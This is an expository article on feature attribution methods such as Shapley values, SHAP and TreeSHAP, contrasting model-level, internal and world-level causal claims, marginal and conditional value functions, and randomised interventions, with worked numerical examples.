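# Testing feature attributions against randomised interventions: when they reveal causes and when they do not

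## What an attribution says and what a causal claim requires

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. For a single prediction, they score how much each input, or each internal part of the model, contributed. The best-known score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Attributions are used in medicine, finance and hiring, and people often interpret them as causes. Whether that interpretation is justified depends on which causal question they are asking, and an intervention, ideally a randomised one, can test it.

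The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that predicts a price of €300,000 for an apartment, against an average prediction of €310,000 for all apartments. The apartment has an area of 50 square metres, is on the second floor, has a park nearby and does not allow cats. The scores divide the €10,000 shortfall among these four features: −€50,000 for the cat ban, +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area and nothing for the floor.

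The cat ban has the largest score, which a reader could interpret in three ways. It could mean that the model responds to this input, so that entering the same apartment with cats allowed would change the predicted price. This is a model-level effect, the effect of changing a model's input on its output. The score could also mean that some part inside the model, such as a group of branches in a decision tree or a unit in a neural network, affects the output. The internal effect of a part is the change in output when someone alters the part and leaves the input alone. Finally, the score could mean that the ban itself lowers the apartment's real price, so that an owner who lifted it would get a better price. This is a world-level effect, the effect of changing a real variable on a real outcome.

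A model-level claim can be tested with the model alone, by changing an input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. Whoever runs the test should state the values of the other inputs, because the result can depend on them. An internal claim requires access to the model's workings and an intervention on them. A world-level claim requires evidence about apartments. The ecology paper *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* gives the general rule that predicting the effect of an intervention requires an experiment or, failing that, an explicit causal model that includes all common causes, even unobserved ones. A model can respond strongly to an input that has no effect on the real outcome, so evidence for a claim at one level does not establish a claim at the next.

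### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

In his 1953 paper *A value for n-person games*, Lloyd Shapley worked out what taking part in a cooperative game is worth to each player. Lundberg and Lee brought the idea into wide use for machine learning, under the name SHAP, with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The features become the players and the model's output becomes the payout. Let $N$ be the set of $d$ features, and let the value function $v(S)$ be the output assigned to a set $S$ of known features when the others count as missing (what "missing" should mean is a modelling choice, and a contested one). The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

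$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output from adding $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of all the features. The sum is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orderings.

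Only this formula satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that contribute equally to every set. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, whatever set it joins. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. (Shapley's own paper has three axioms; modern accounts usually list four.) All four concern how to divide a total once somebody has chosen $v$, and none concerns the world or the inside of the model.

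Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the smallest example that shows the formula at work. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, the input is $(1, 1)$, and a missing feature takes the value 0. Then $v(\emptyset) = v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. If feature 1 arrives first it adds 0, and if it arrives second it adds 1. The two orders have equal weight, so

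$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This game also shows why the axioms determine the scores uniquely. Its value is 1 when every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group a score of 0, while symmetry and efficiency force an equal split within it. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity, in the form that also covers weights, fixes all the scores.

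Setting either feature to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, so its model-level effect is 1, twice its score. At the same input, the model $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ also has scores of ½ and ½, but setting one feature to 0 leaves an output of ½. The effect of changing one input can therefore differ between two models with identical attributions, because averaging over orders loses the information that distinguishes them.

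Sarpong and Commey list three causal statements that have appeared in published applied papers:

- that a feature caused the prediction to be positive;
- that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by $\phi_i$;
- that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

They hold that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. That seems right for the world-level claim about the underlying phenomenon. The one-unit claim has a simpler problem. It concerns only the model, so anyone who has the model can check it, and it fails even for linear models. If a model adds €2,000 per square metre and the average apartment has 45 square metres, an apartment of 50 square metres gets a score of +€10,000 for its area. One more square metre still adds only €2,000. The claim that a feature caused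 a positive prediction, if it means that the prediction would not have been positive without the feature, holds for the product above and fails for the average, though the scores are the same.

### Tree ensembles and neural networks

A decision tree produces a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the floor area exceeds 60 square metres or whether the building bans cats. Each answer selects a branch, and the leaf at the end of the last branch holds a number. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees. A random forest fits each tree to a random resample of the data and averages their outputs. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. Because Shapley values are additive, those of a forest are the averages of the values of its trees. The internal parts of an ensemble are its tests and leaves, which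 anyone can read, but reading several hundred trees gives little understanding of the whole model.

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer applies a function with adjustable weights to the list it receives and produces a new list, called its activations. The final list is the network's output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. A single activation often has no obvious meaning, so researchers may use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features can receive attribution scores just as inputs can.

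*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal accurately, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer, since something in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations with other values changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal within the model under the conditions of the test.

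Even then the effect may be unspecific, because damage to almost any active part of a network changes its output somehow. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard. There, a prompt contains a cue that names a deliberately wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the cue usually moves the model to that answer. The question is whether the model's explanation of its answer depends on which option the cue named. Swapping the internal representation of one cue for that of another counts as evidence only if it shifts the explanation towards the new cue, and does so by more than a matched intervention that carries no information about the cue.

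A test of attributions at this level compares scores with measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes one for sparse-autoencoder features, using pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. The test first checks that the edit moves the chosen output measure in the expected direction. It then ablates each candidate feature in the edited sentence, removing the feature's contribution, and measures how much of the edit's effect came from that feature. Finally, it correlates these amounts with the scores from each attribution method. The correlations leave out features with a score of zero because, with 32,768 features, including them would mostly reward agreement about which features to exclude.

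### Structural causal models

World-level claims need a way to express the difference between what goes together and what would happen if somebody stepped in. The usual one is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed. It has four parts, as *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) sets out: the variables $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ to explain, background variables $U_1, \ldots, U_n$ from outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and for each $X_i$ a function that sets its value,

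$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, the variables that influence it directly. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. The sign := marks a one-way assignment, so if a cat ban lowers the price, cutting the price need not bring in a ban.

An intervention, $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. In the graph, this removes every arrow into $X$ and leaves everything else unchanged. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this differs from conditioning, which only selects the cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$.

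An invented housing market makes the gap concrete. Half the buildings are well kept ($C = 1$) and half are not ($C = 0$). Nine in ten of the well-kept buildings ban cats ($X = 1$), and one in ten of the others. The price in thousands of euros is

$$Y := 280 + 40C - 10X$$

so a ban costs the owner €10,000. But apartments with a ban sell for 280 + 36 − 10 = 306 on average, and those without one for 280 + 4 = 284. Going by observation, a ban goes with a price €22,000 higher. Under $do(X = 1)$ and $do(X = 0)$, by contrast, half the buildings are well kept in both cases, and the averages are 290 and 300.

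An analyst who had recorded upkeep could recover the −€10,000 effect without an experiment, by comparing apartments with and without a ban among well-kept buildings and then among the rest. Without that record, the analyst could not recover it, because the data on bans and prices fit a world where bans add €22,000 just as well. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states generally that measuring the parents of $X$ makes the effect computable from passive observation, but that the effect is a property of the causal model, not of the observed distribution.

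Upkeep in this market is a confounder, a common cause of the variable in question and the outcome. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome, as when a ban shrinks the pool of buyers and the smaller pool lowers the price. A collider is a common effect, as when a ban and a high asking price each keep an apartment on the market for longer. An analyst who wants the total effect of the ban should adjust for the confounder but not the mediator. Adjusting for the collider creates a spurious association. Among apartments that sell slowly, those without a ban tend to have a high asking price, even if bans and asking prices are unrelated in the market as a whole. A model trained only to predict well can use all three kinds of variable to improve its predictions, and its training does not distinguish between them.

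### What random assignment does and does not settle

Analysts can seldom record every confounder, and they cannot check from the data whether they have. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) emphasises the assumptions that underlie every causal inference. Random assignment removes the need for the most troublesome one, that every confounder has been recorded. Suppose a city decides by coin flip which buildings must ban cats. The coin flip replaces the old function for $X$, which removes the arrows to bans from upkeep and from every other earlier cause, including those nobody has thought of.

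The two groups of buildings now differ only by chance in everything that came before the flip. In the terms of *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, the assignment is independent of the potential outcomes, which are the prices each apartment would fetch with and without a ban. The observed difference between the group averages therefore estimates the ban's effect, −€10,000 in the invented market. Some imbalance remains in any finite sample, but it tends to shrink as the sample grows and statisticians can estimate its size, neither of which is guaranteed when an official picks the buildings by hand.

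The same intervention on a model's inputs takes one more run, since the experimenter already sets them. Intervening on activations inside a network is less straightforward. On ordinary text, two internal features may rise together because an earlier layer drives both. Setting one of them to a random value, chosen independently of the prompt, removes the earlier layer's influence on that feature.

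The coin flip identifies the effect of the ban but not how the ban produces it. The ban may keep buyers with cats away, so fewer people bid, or it may suggest a fussy owners' association, so everybody bids less. Both explanations would produce the same −€10,000 in the experiment. Telling them apart requires another intervention, such as holding the number of bidders fixed and checking whether a ban still lowers the price. The average also doesn't show how the ban affects any single apartment. It would be the same if every apartment lost €10,000, or if half lost €30,000 and the other half gained €10,000.

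Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. If ablating a circuit (a set of connected components) changes a model's behaviour, that shows the ablation has an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour is located only in that circuit or that the same intervention would work on a new kind of prompt. They regard counterfactual claims about what a given change would have done to one particular output as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

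## How Shapley values treat missing features

The Shapley formula needs an output $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of known features, but most models accept only complete inputs. To get an output for an apartment's floor area alone, an analyst must fill in values for the floor level, the park and the cat ban. Analysts commonly do this in one of two ways, and when features are correlated, the choice can change the scores a great deal and even reverse their signs.

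### Two value functions

Both versions keep the known features at their values in the input $x$ and average the model's output over possible values of the missing ones. They differ in where those values come from. Let $X$ be a random case from the data, $x_S$ the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the random case's values for the missing features. The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

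It averages over the cases that share the known values. The marginal value function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

It draws the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known values are.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, illustrates the difference with a small table of data. For the conditional version, the analyst keeps only the rows that match the known values and averages the model's outputs on them. For the marginal version, the analyst keeps every row, overwrites the known columns with the values from the input being explained, and averages the outputs on the altered rows. Each row's missing features still come from the same row, so they keep their relations with each other but not with the known features. A cruder variant draws each missing feature separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports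 that analysts found this variant the clearest, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, but to estimate it they assumed that the features were independent, which reduced it to the marginal one. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) presented *shapr*, a package for computing conditional values, and found that almost all other packages computed only marginal values. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP method for tree ensembles, also use the marginal version by default but offer a path-dependent one.

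This is largely because the marginal version is easier to estimate. It only requires pasting the input's known values into other rows of data. The conditional version needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. Ten features have 1,024 such sets, and few rows in a real dataset match an input exactly on several features. An analyst can assume a convenient distribution, give more weight to rows that resemble the input, or train a generative model to fill in the missing values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also describes surrogate models, which learn to predict the original model's output from any subset of its features.

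Based on simulations, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) recommended assuming a distribution only when the analyst can specify it almost correctly, and otherwise using a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model under study. Conditional scores can therefore contain an estimation error that marginal scores avoid, and its size is hard to establish. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found no earlier method that used the conditional value function and provided valid large-sample confidence intervals.

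### A model that ignores one of its inputs

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ returns its first input and does not use its second. Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation $r = 0.8$, and the input to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The average output is 0 and the output here is 1, so the two scores must add up to 1.

Three of the four values of $v$ are the same in both versions. With nothing known, the average output is 0. Once $x_1$ is known, the output is 1, whether or not $x_2$ is known too. The versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The conditional version then needs the mean of $X_1$ among cases with $X_2 = 1$. For normally distributed features, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the standard formula, which for two features is

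$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = \mu_1 + \frac{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\text{Var}(X_2)}\,(x_2 - \mu_2) = 0 + \frac{0.8}{1}\,(1 - 0) = 0.8$$

The marginal version ignores the value of $x_2$ when it draws $X_1$, so it gives the overall mean of 0.

| Known features | $v_{\text{cond}}$ | $v_{\text{marg}}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

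Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives, in the conditional version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4$$

and in the marginal version,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

For other inputs and correlations, the same steps give conditional scores of $\phi_1 = x_1 - r x_2/2$ and $\phi_2 = r x_2/2$, a special case of a formula that Rozenfeld derives for linear models. The unused feature gets credit only when $r \neq 0$. If $x_2$ goes from 1 to −1, the model still returns 1, but the conditional scores change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.4 and −0.4.

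This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that never changes the output of $v$, because learning $x_2$ changes $v_{\text{cond}}$ from 0 to 0.8. The marginal version also provides a stronger guarantee, that a feature the model doesn't use scores zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that the conditional version provides this guarantee only if the features are independent.

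The effect also appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they scored body mass index along with the model's inputs, its marginal score was zero, but the conditional version gave it credit and gave the other features less. Conditional scores thus depend on which features the analyst chooses to score, including features the model never receives.

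### The case for the marginal version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a score of 0.4 for an unused feature is simply wrong. They distinguish the true features of an object from the numbers that somebody enters into the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but a user can enter a different number, and only the entered numbers cause the output. If $Y$ is the model's output, then setting the inputs in $S$ and leaving the distribution of the others as it was gives

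$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditioning on the inputs in $S$ would also change the distribution of the other inputs, so the resulting score would mix the influence of both groups. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was already the right quantity, and estimating the conditional expectation more accurately makes the explanation worse.

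Aas and colleagues had produced such estimates because they regarded the assumption of independent features as an error to correct. Both teams ran experiments to support their position, but the results can't settle which definition is right because each team built its own definition into the test. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as the truth. In their simulation with ten features and skewed data, the marginal method had an average error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method.

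The experiments show that the choice matters in practice. In a model of mortgage default with 28 features, Aas and colleagues compared the two versions for groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under the marginal method.

Rozenfeld adds a causal argument against the conditional version. In the example above, $x_2$ gets 0 when $x_1$ is added first and 0.8 when $x_2$ is added first. The first result would be appropriate if $x_1$ influenced $x_2$, and the second if $x_2$ influenced $x_1$. The conditional score averages the two, so Rozenfeld argues that using it amounts to inferring causation from correlation, in both directions at once. This is a good objection to interpreting the 0.4 as an effect. It has less force if the 0.4 only describes how much $x_2$ reveals about the prediction, since that requires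 no assumption about which feature influences which.

### Impossible inputs

The marginal version also has a problem, because pasting values between rows can create unrealistic cases. Rozenfeld, who prefers this version, gives the example of a model that uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, where pasting produces 15-year-olds with licences. Jullum and colleagues object that the model never saw such combinations in training, so its output on them has little practical relevance. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (the data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie), and they tested how much damage the pasting does.

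One experiment used 10,000 synthetic data points with 20 features each, at several levels of noise. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden variable, which was either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree ensemble learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features had the five largest scores. The marginal version failed in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest, while the conditional version failed far less often. The marginal version failed because it combines features from different points. Combining a 0 point with a 1 point creates a row with mixed readings, which the model flags as an outlier even if both original points were normal.

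This is close to the hardest possible case for the marginal version, because the model's only task was to detect broken correlations. A linear model treats unusual inputs the same way as ordinary ones, and its marginal score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, with coefficient $\beta_i$ and mean $\mu_i$, however strongly the features are correlated. For a flexible model such as a neural network, the marginal scores can depend on behaviour on unusual inputs that training never controlled. The scores still describe what the model does with those inputs, but a user may have no reason to care about that behaviour.

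Frye and colleagues also showed how marginal scores can hide a bias. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks.

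If the new network no longer responds to the entry for sex, zero is the right answer to the model-level question. But other entries evidently carry much of the same information, so the network may still treat men and women differently, and the zero would not reveal this. The conditional version does give a warning, but an imprecise one, because it gives the same scores to any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. It therefore cannot distinguish a model that uses sex directly from one that uses a substitute. Chen and colleagues point out that one can also find such substitutes by looking for correlations between the sensitive feature and the model's inputs.

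### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the user's goal. They recommend the marginal version to users who want to know how a particular model behaves, and the conditional version to users who treat the model only as a tool for studying relationships in the data. They illustrate these uses with two experiments, both on linear models.

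The first experiment used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked once by their marginal Shapley values and once by their conditional ones. Up to ten of the highest-ranked features were then set to the population mean, one after another, and the change in the log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear, was recorded. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, because the conditional ranking included some features that were merely correlated with the ones the model relied on.

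The marginal ranking was almost certain to do better in this experiment, because in a linear model $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly the amount by which the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its mean. The experiment therefore checks the ranking against the same quantity that produced it. It confirms that marginal scores can be used to answer the question a rejected applicant might ask about the bank's model. No real applicant changed anything, so the experiment does not measure whether such changes would make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

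The second experiment used real RNA-seq data, which measure gene activity, from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated the patients' response to a drug so that they would know which genes caused it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Both versions found more of the 40 causal genes than a random ranking would, and the conditional version had found more than the marginal one at every position in the list.

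The conditional version gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the Lasso had kept, including some causal genes it had dropped. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated genes, marginal scores recovered more causal genes, about as well as conditional scores had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

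The simulation made causal genes unusually easy to find, because all 40 were measured and only noise otherwise affected the response. Conditional Shapley values give credit to any gene that is correlated with a useful predictor, even if the gene itself has no effect. In real patients, a gene might be correlated with drug response only because disease subtype affects both, and it would also receive credit.

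Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each outcome $y$, then the conditional value $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ equals $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given only the known features. They checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, mostly about the use of other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single original forest. Scores that are "true to the data" therefore reflect which features help to predict the outcome, and a feature can help to predict an outcome without affecting it.

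### What "interventional" SHAP intervenes on

The SHAP software calls the marginal version "interventional". According to *Causal SHAP* (2025), the SHAP documentation uses the do-operator for a quantity that approximates the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues gave the same quantity a causal meaning, but only for the technical system that turns inputs into an output, and they state that they make no claim about causal relations outside the computer. To compute the quantity, a program changes some numbers in a table and runs the model again, without changing the apartments, patients or borrowers that the table describes. A reader who knows the word "interventional" from medicine or economics may wrongly expect it to mean an effect on patients or prices.

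When the features are independent, the two versions agree, because knowing some features then gives no information about the others. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, consider this assumption unrealistic for most real-world data. Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree only when the features are mutually independent, but the functions can also agree for a particular model and input when the features are dependent. In the example with $r = 0.8$, both versions give scores of 1 and 0 at the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

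The two versions can agree on scores that are not causal. In the invented housing market from the previous section, a model whose only input is whether cats are banned predicts €306,000 with a ban and €284,000 without one. Its average prediction is €295,000. With only one feature, the versions cannot differ, and both give a ban a score of +€11,000. Changing the model's input from no ban to a ban raises the prediction by €22,000, but imposing a real ban would cost the owner €10,000.

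Suppose the model also takes upkeep as an input and has learned the true price equation, $280 + 40C - 10X$ in thousands of euros. For a well-kept apartment with a ban, it predicts €310,000, €15,000 above the average. The marginal version divides this difference into +€20,000 for upkeep and −€5,000 for the ban. The conditional version gives +€10,000 and +€5,000, so the ban gets a positive score even though it lowers the model's prediction. The marginal score has the right sign, but it is half the true effect because half of all apartments have a ban.

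But this success depends on facts about the market that no Shapley calculation can supply. The model's equation must match the one that sets real prices, which here requires the inputs to include upkeep, the common cause. The ban must also leave the other inputs unchanged. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* expresses this last requirement, for all features at once, as a causal graph with no dependencies between them. Upkeep does not meet the requirement, because good upkeep raises the chance of a ban from one in ten to nine in ten. Its marginal score of +€20,000 is half of €40,000, the gain from good upkeep if the ban stays as it is. Since renovating a neglected building also makes a ban more likely, it would raise the price by only €32,000 on average. Value functions that use a causal graph can include this link if it is known.

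## Attributions in tree ensembles

A trained tree stores its tests, its leaves and the number of training cases that went down each branch. TreeSHAP uses these counts to fill in for missing features, which makes Shapley values fast to compute even for thousands of trees. In one of its two versions, the counts also make the attributions depend on the order of the tests in a tree, so they can differ between two trees that always give the same prediction.

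### Split gain and permutation importance

Two other common scores rate each feature for a whole dataset, not for one prediction. Split gain is the total reduction in training error from the splits on a feature. Permutation importance is how much the trained model's error rises when the feature's values are shuffled among the cases in a test set.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare such scores on two small trees that predict a patient's risk of a disease. Half the patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. The simple tree splits on fever first and predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for all others. The modified tree splits on cough first and adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough. The modified tree relies more on cough, yet with mean squared error as the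 error measure, the gain for cough falls from 800 to 625, while the gain for fever rises from 400 to 800. This happens because the lower split in each tree gets most of the credit for the joint effect of the two symptoms, and the extra weight on cough moved cough to the upper split.

Permutation importance changes correctly here, rising from 1,600 to 2,050 for cough and staying at 1,600 for fever. Lundberg and colleagues call a score inconsistent if it can fall when a model relies more on the feature. Split gain and simple split counts are inconsistent, but permutation importance and SHAP are not.

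Permutation importance shuffles a feature's column, which is a randomised intervention on the model's input. It therefore measures a model-level effect, but on the model's error rather than its output. Like the marginal value function, it can create impossible inputs.

The flaw in split gain does not always matter in practice. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, to predict from thirteen features of students' behaviour whether they would answer a question correctly. They then removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. Removing the features that TreeSHAP ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, but removing those ranked highest by split gain or permutation reduced it about as much. However, a retrained model can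 use a correlated feature in place of the one removed, so this test partly measures how replaceable a feature is.

The same test exposed a bug in an early version of the data, which let the training labels leak into a feature for the difficulty of each skill. The trees relied on this feature so heavily that it received 36% of the total SHAP importance, and this reliance lowered the model's AUC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on the test data from about 0.77 to 0.63. The feature's high SHAP score correctly showed that the model relied on it, but would have misled anyone who wanted to learn about the students.

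### How TreeSHAP works

One way to calculate $v(S)$ for a tree is to send the input down from the top. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the branch that fits the input. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Repeating this for all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features is impractical for all but small models.

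TreeSHAP avoids the repetition by working leaf by leaf. Let leaf $\ell$ hold the value $\nu_\ell$. For each feature $i$ on the path to this leaf, let $o_{i\ell}$ be 1 if the input passes every test on $i$ along the path and 0 otherwise, and let $z_{i\ell}$ be the product of the branch shares at those tests. The value function is then a sum of products over leaves, a structure that *QuadraSHAP* (2026) also uses:

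$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} \nu_\ell \prod_{i \in S} o_{i\ell} \prod_{i \notin S} z_{i\ell}$$

Features that do not appear on the path have a factor of 1 and drop out. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ replaces $z_{i\ell}$ with $o_{i\ell}$, so the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\ell} \nu_\ell\,(o_{i\ell} - z_{i\ell})\,W_{i\ell}$$

where $W_{i\ell}$ is the average product of the other features' factors over all sets, with the usual Shapley weights. These weights depend only on the size of a set. The algorithm therefore needs one running total for each size, not a separate term for each set. On its way down a branch, it updates the totals with the factors of each new feature. If the path tests the same feature again, the algorithm takes the old factors out and puts the combined ones in. At the leaf, it takes out each feature in turn to find that feature's $W_{i\ell}$.

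For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, the running time grows as $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^M$ for the direct method. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reviews several faster versions developed since then, including one for graphics processors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes one that takes time proportional to $D$ instead of $D^2$ for each leaf but is less numerically stable, so rounding errors can accumulate even though the algorithm is mathematically exact.

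The method described so far is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. The marginal version uses a background dataset instead of the counts, and its running time grows with the number of background cases. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) notes that the software's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 cases. This range is a compromise between running time and accuracy, because the variance of the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of cases. For CatBoost, a boosting program that applies the same test across a whole level of a tree, the paper derives a formula that needs no background data, since the trained trees already contain the necessary shares.

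### Two trees that compute the same function

A small example separates the two versions. Of 100 training cases with two yes-or-no features, 40 are (0,0), 10 are (0,1), 10 are (1,0) and 40 are (1,1). Tree A splits on $x_1$ only. Tree B splits on $x_2$ first and then on $x_1$ in both branches. Both trees compute $10x_1$, so no input can tell them apart. At the input (1,1), the values of $v$ are:

| Known features | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, marginal |
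| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_1$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

For tree A, the path-dependent scores are 5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Tree B has two leaves with the value 10. One lies behind $x_2 = 1$, where 40 of the 50 cases have $x_1 = 1$, and the other lies behind $x_2 = 0$, where only 10 of the 50 do. The leaf formula gives

$$\phi_1 = 10(1 - 0.8)\,\frac{0.5 + 1}{2} + 10(1 - 0.2)\,\frac{0.5 + 0}{2} = 3.5$$

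$$\phi_2 = 10(1 - 0.5)\,\frac{0.8 + 1}{2} + 10(0 - 0.5)\,\frac{0.2 + 1}{2} = 1.5$$

The marginal version gives (5, 0) for both trees.

*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the problem to the path-dependent version's assumption that the feature at a split is independent of the remaining ones. In the example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ should raise the probability of $x_1 = 1$ from 50% to 80%. Tree B's counts reflect this change because it splits on $x_2$, which tree A never does. As a result, the path-dependent scores match the marginal scores for tree A and the conditional scores, which are (3.5, 1.5) for this function, for tree B. Filom and colleagues show that in general the path-dependent scores approach neither, however large the training set.

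The score of 1.5 for $x_2$ exists only because $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$ in the training data and tree B happens to reflect this. It is not a model-level effect, because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. It is not an internal effect either, because if the test on $x_2$ in tree B were forced to go the other way, the input would reach the other test on $x_1$ and still get a 10.

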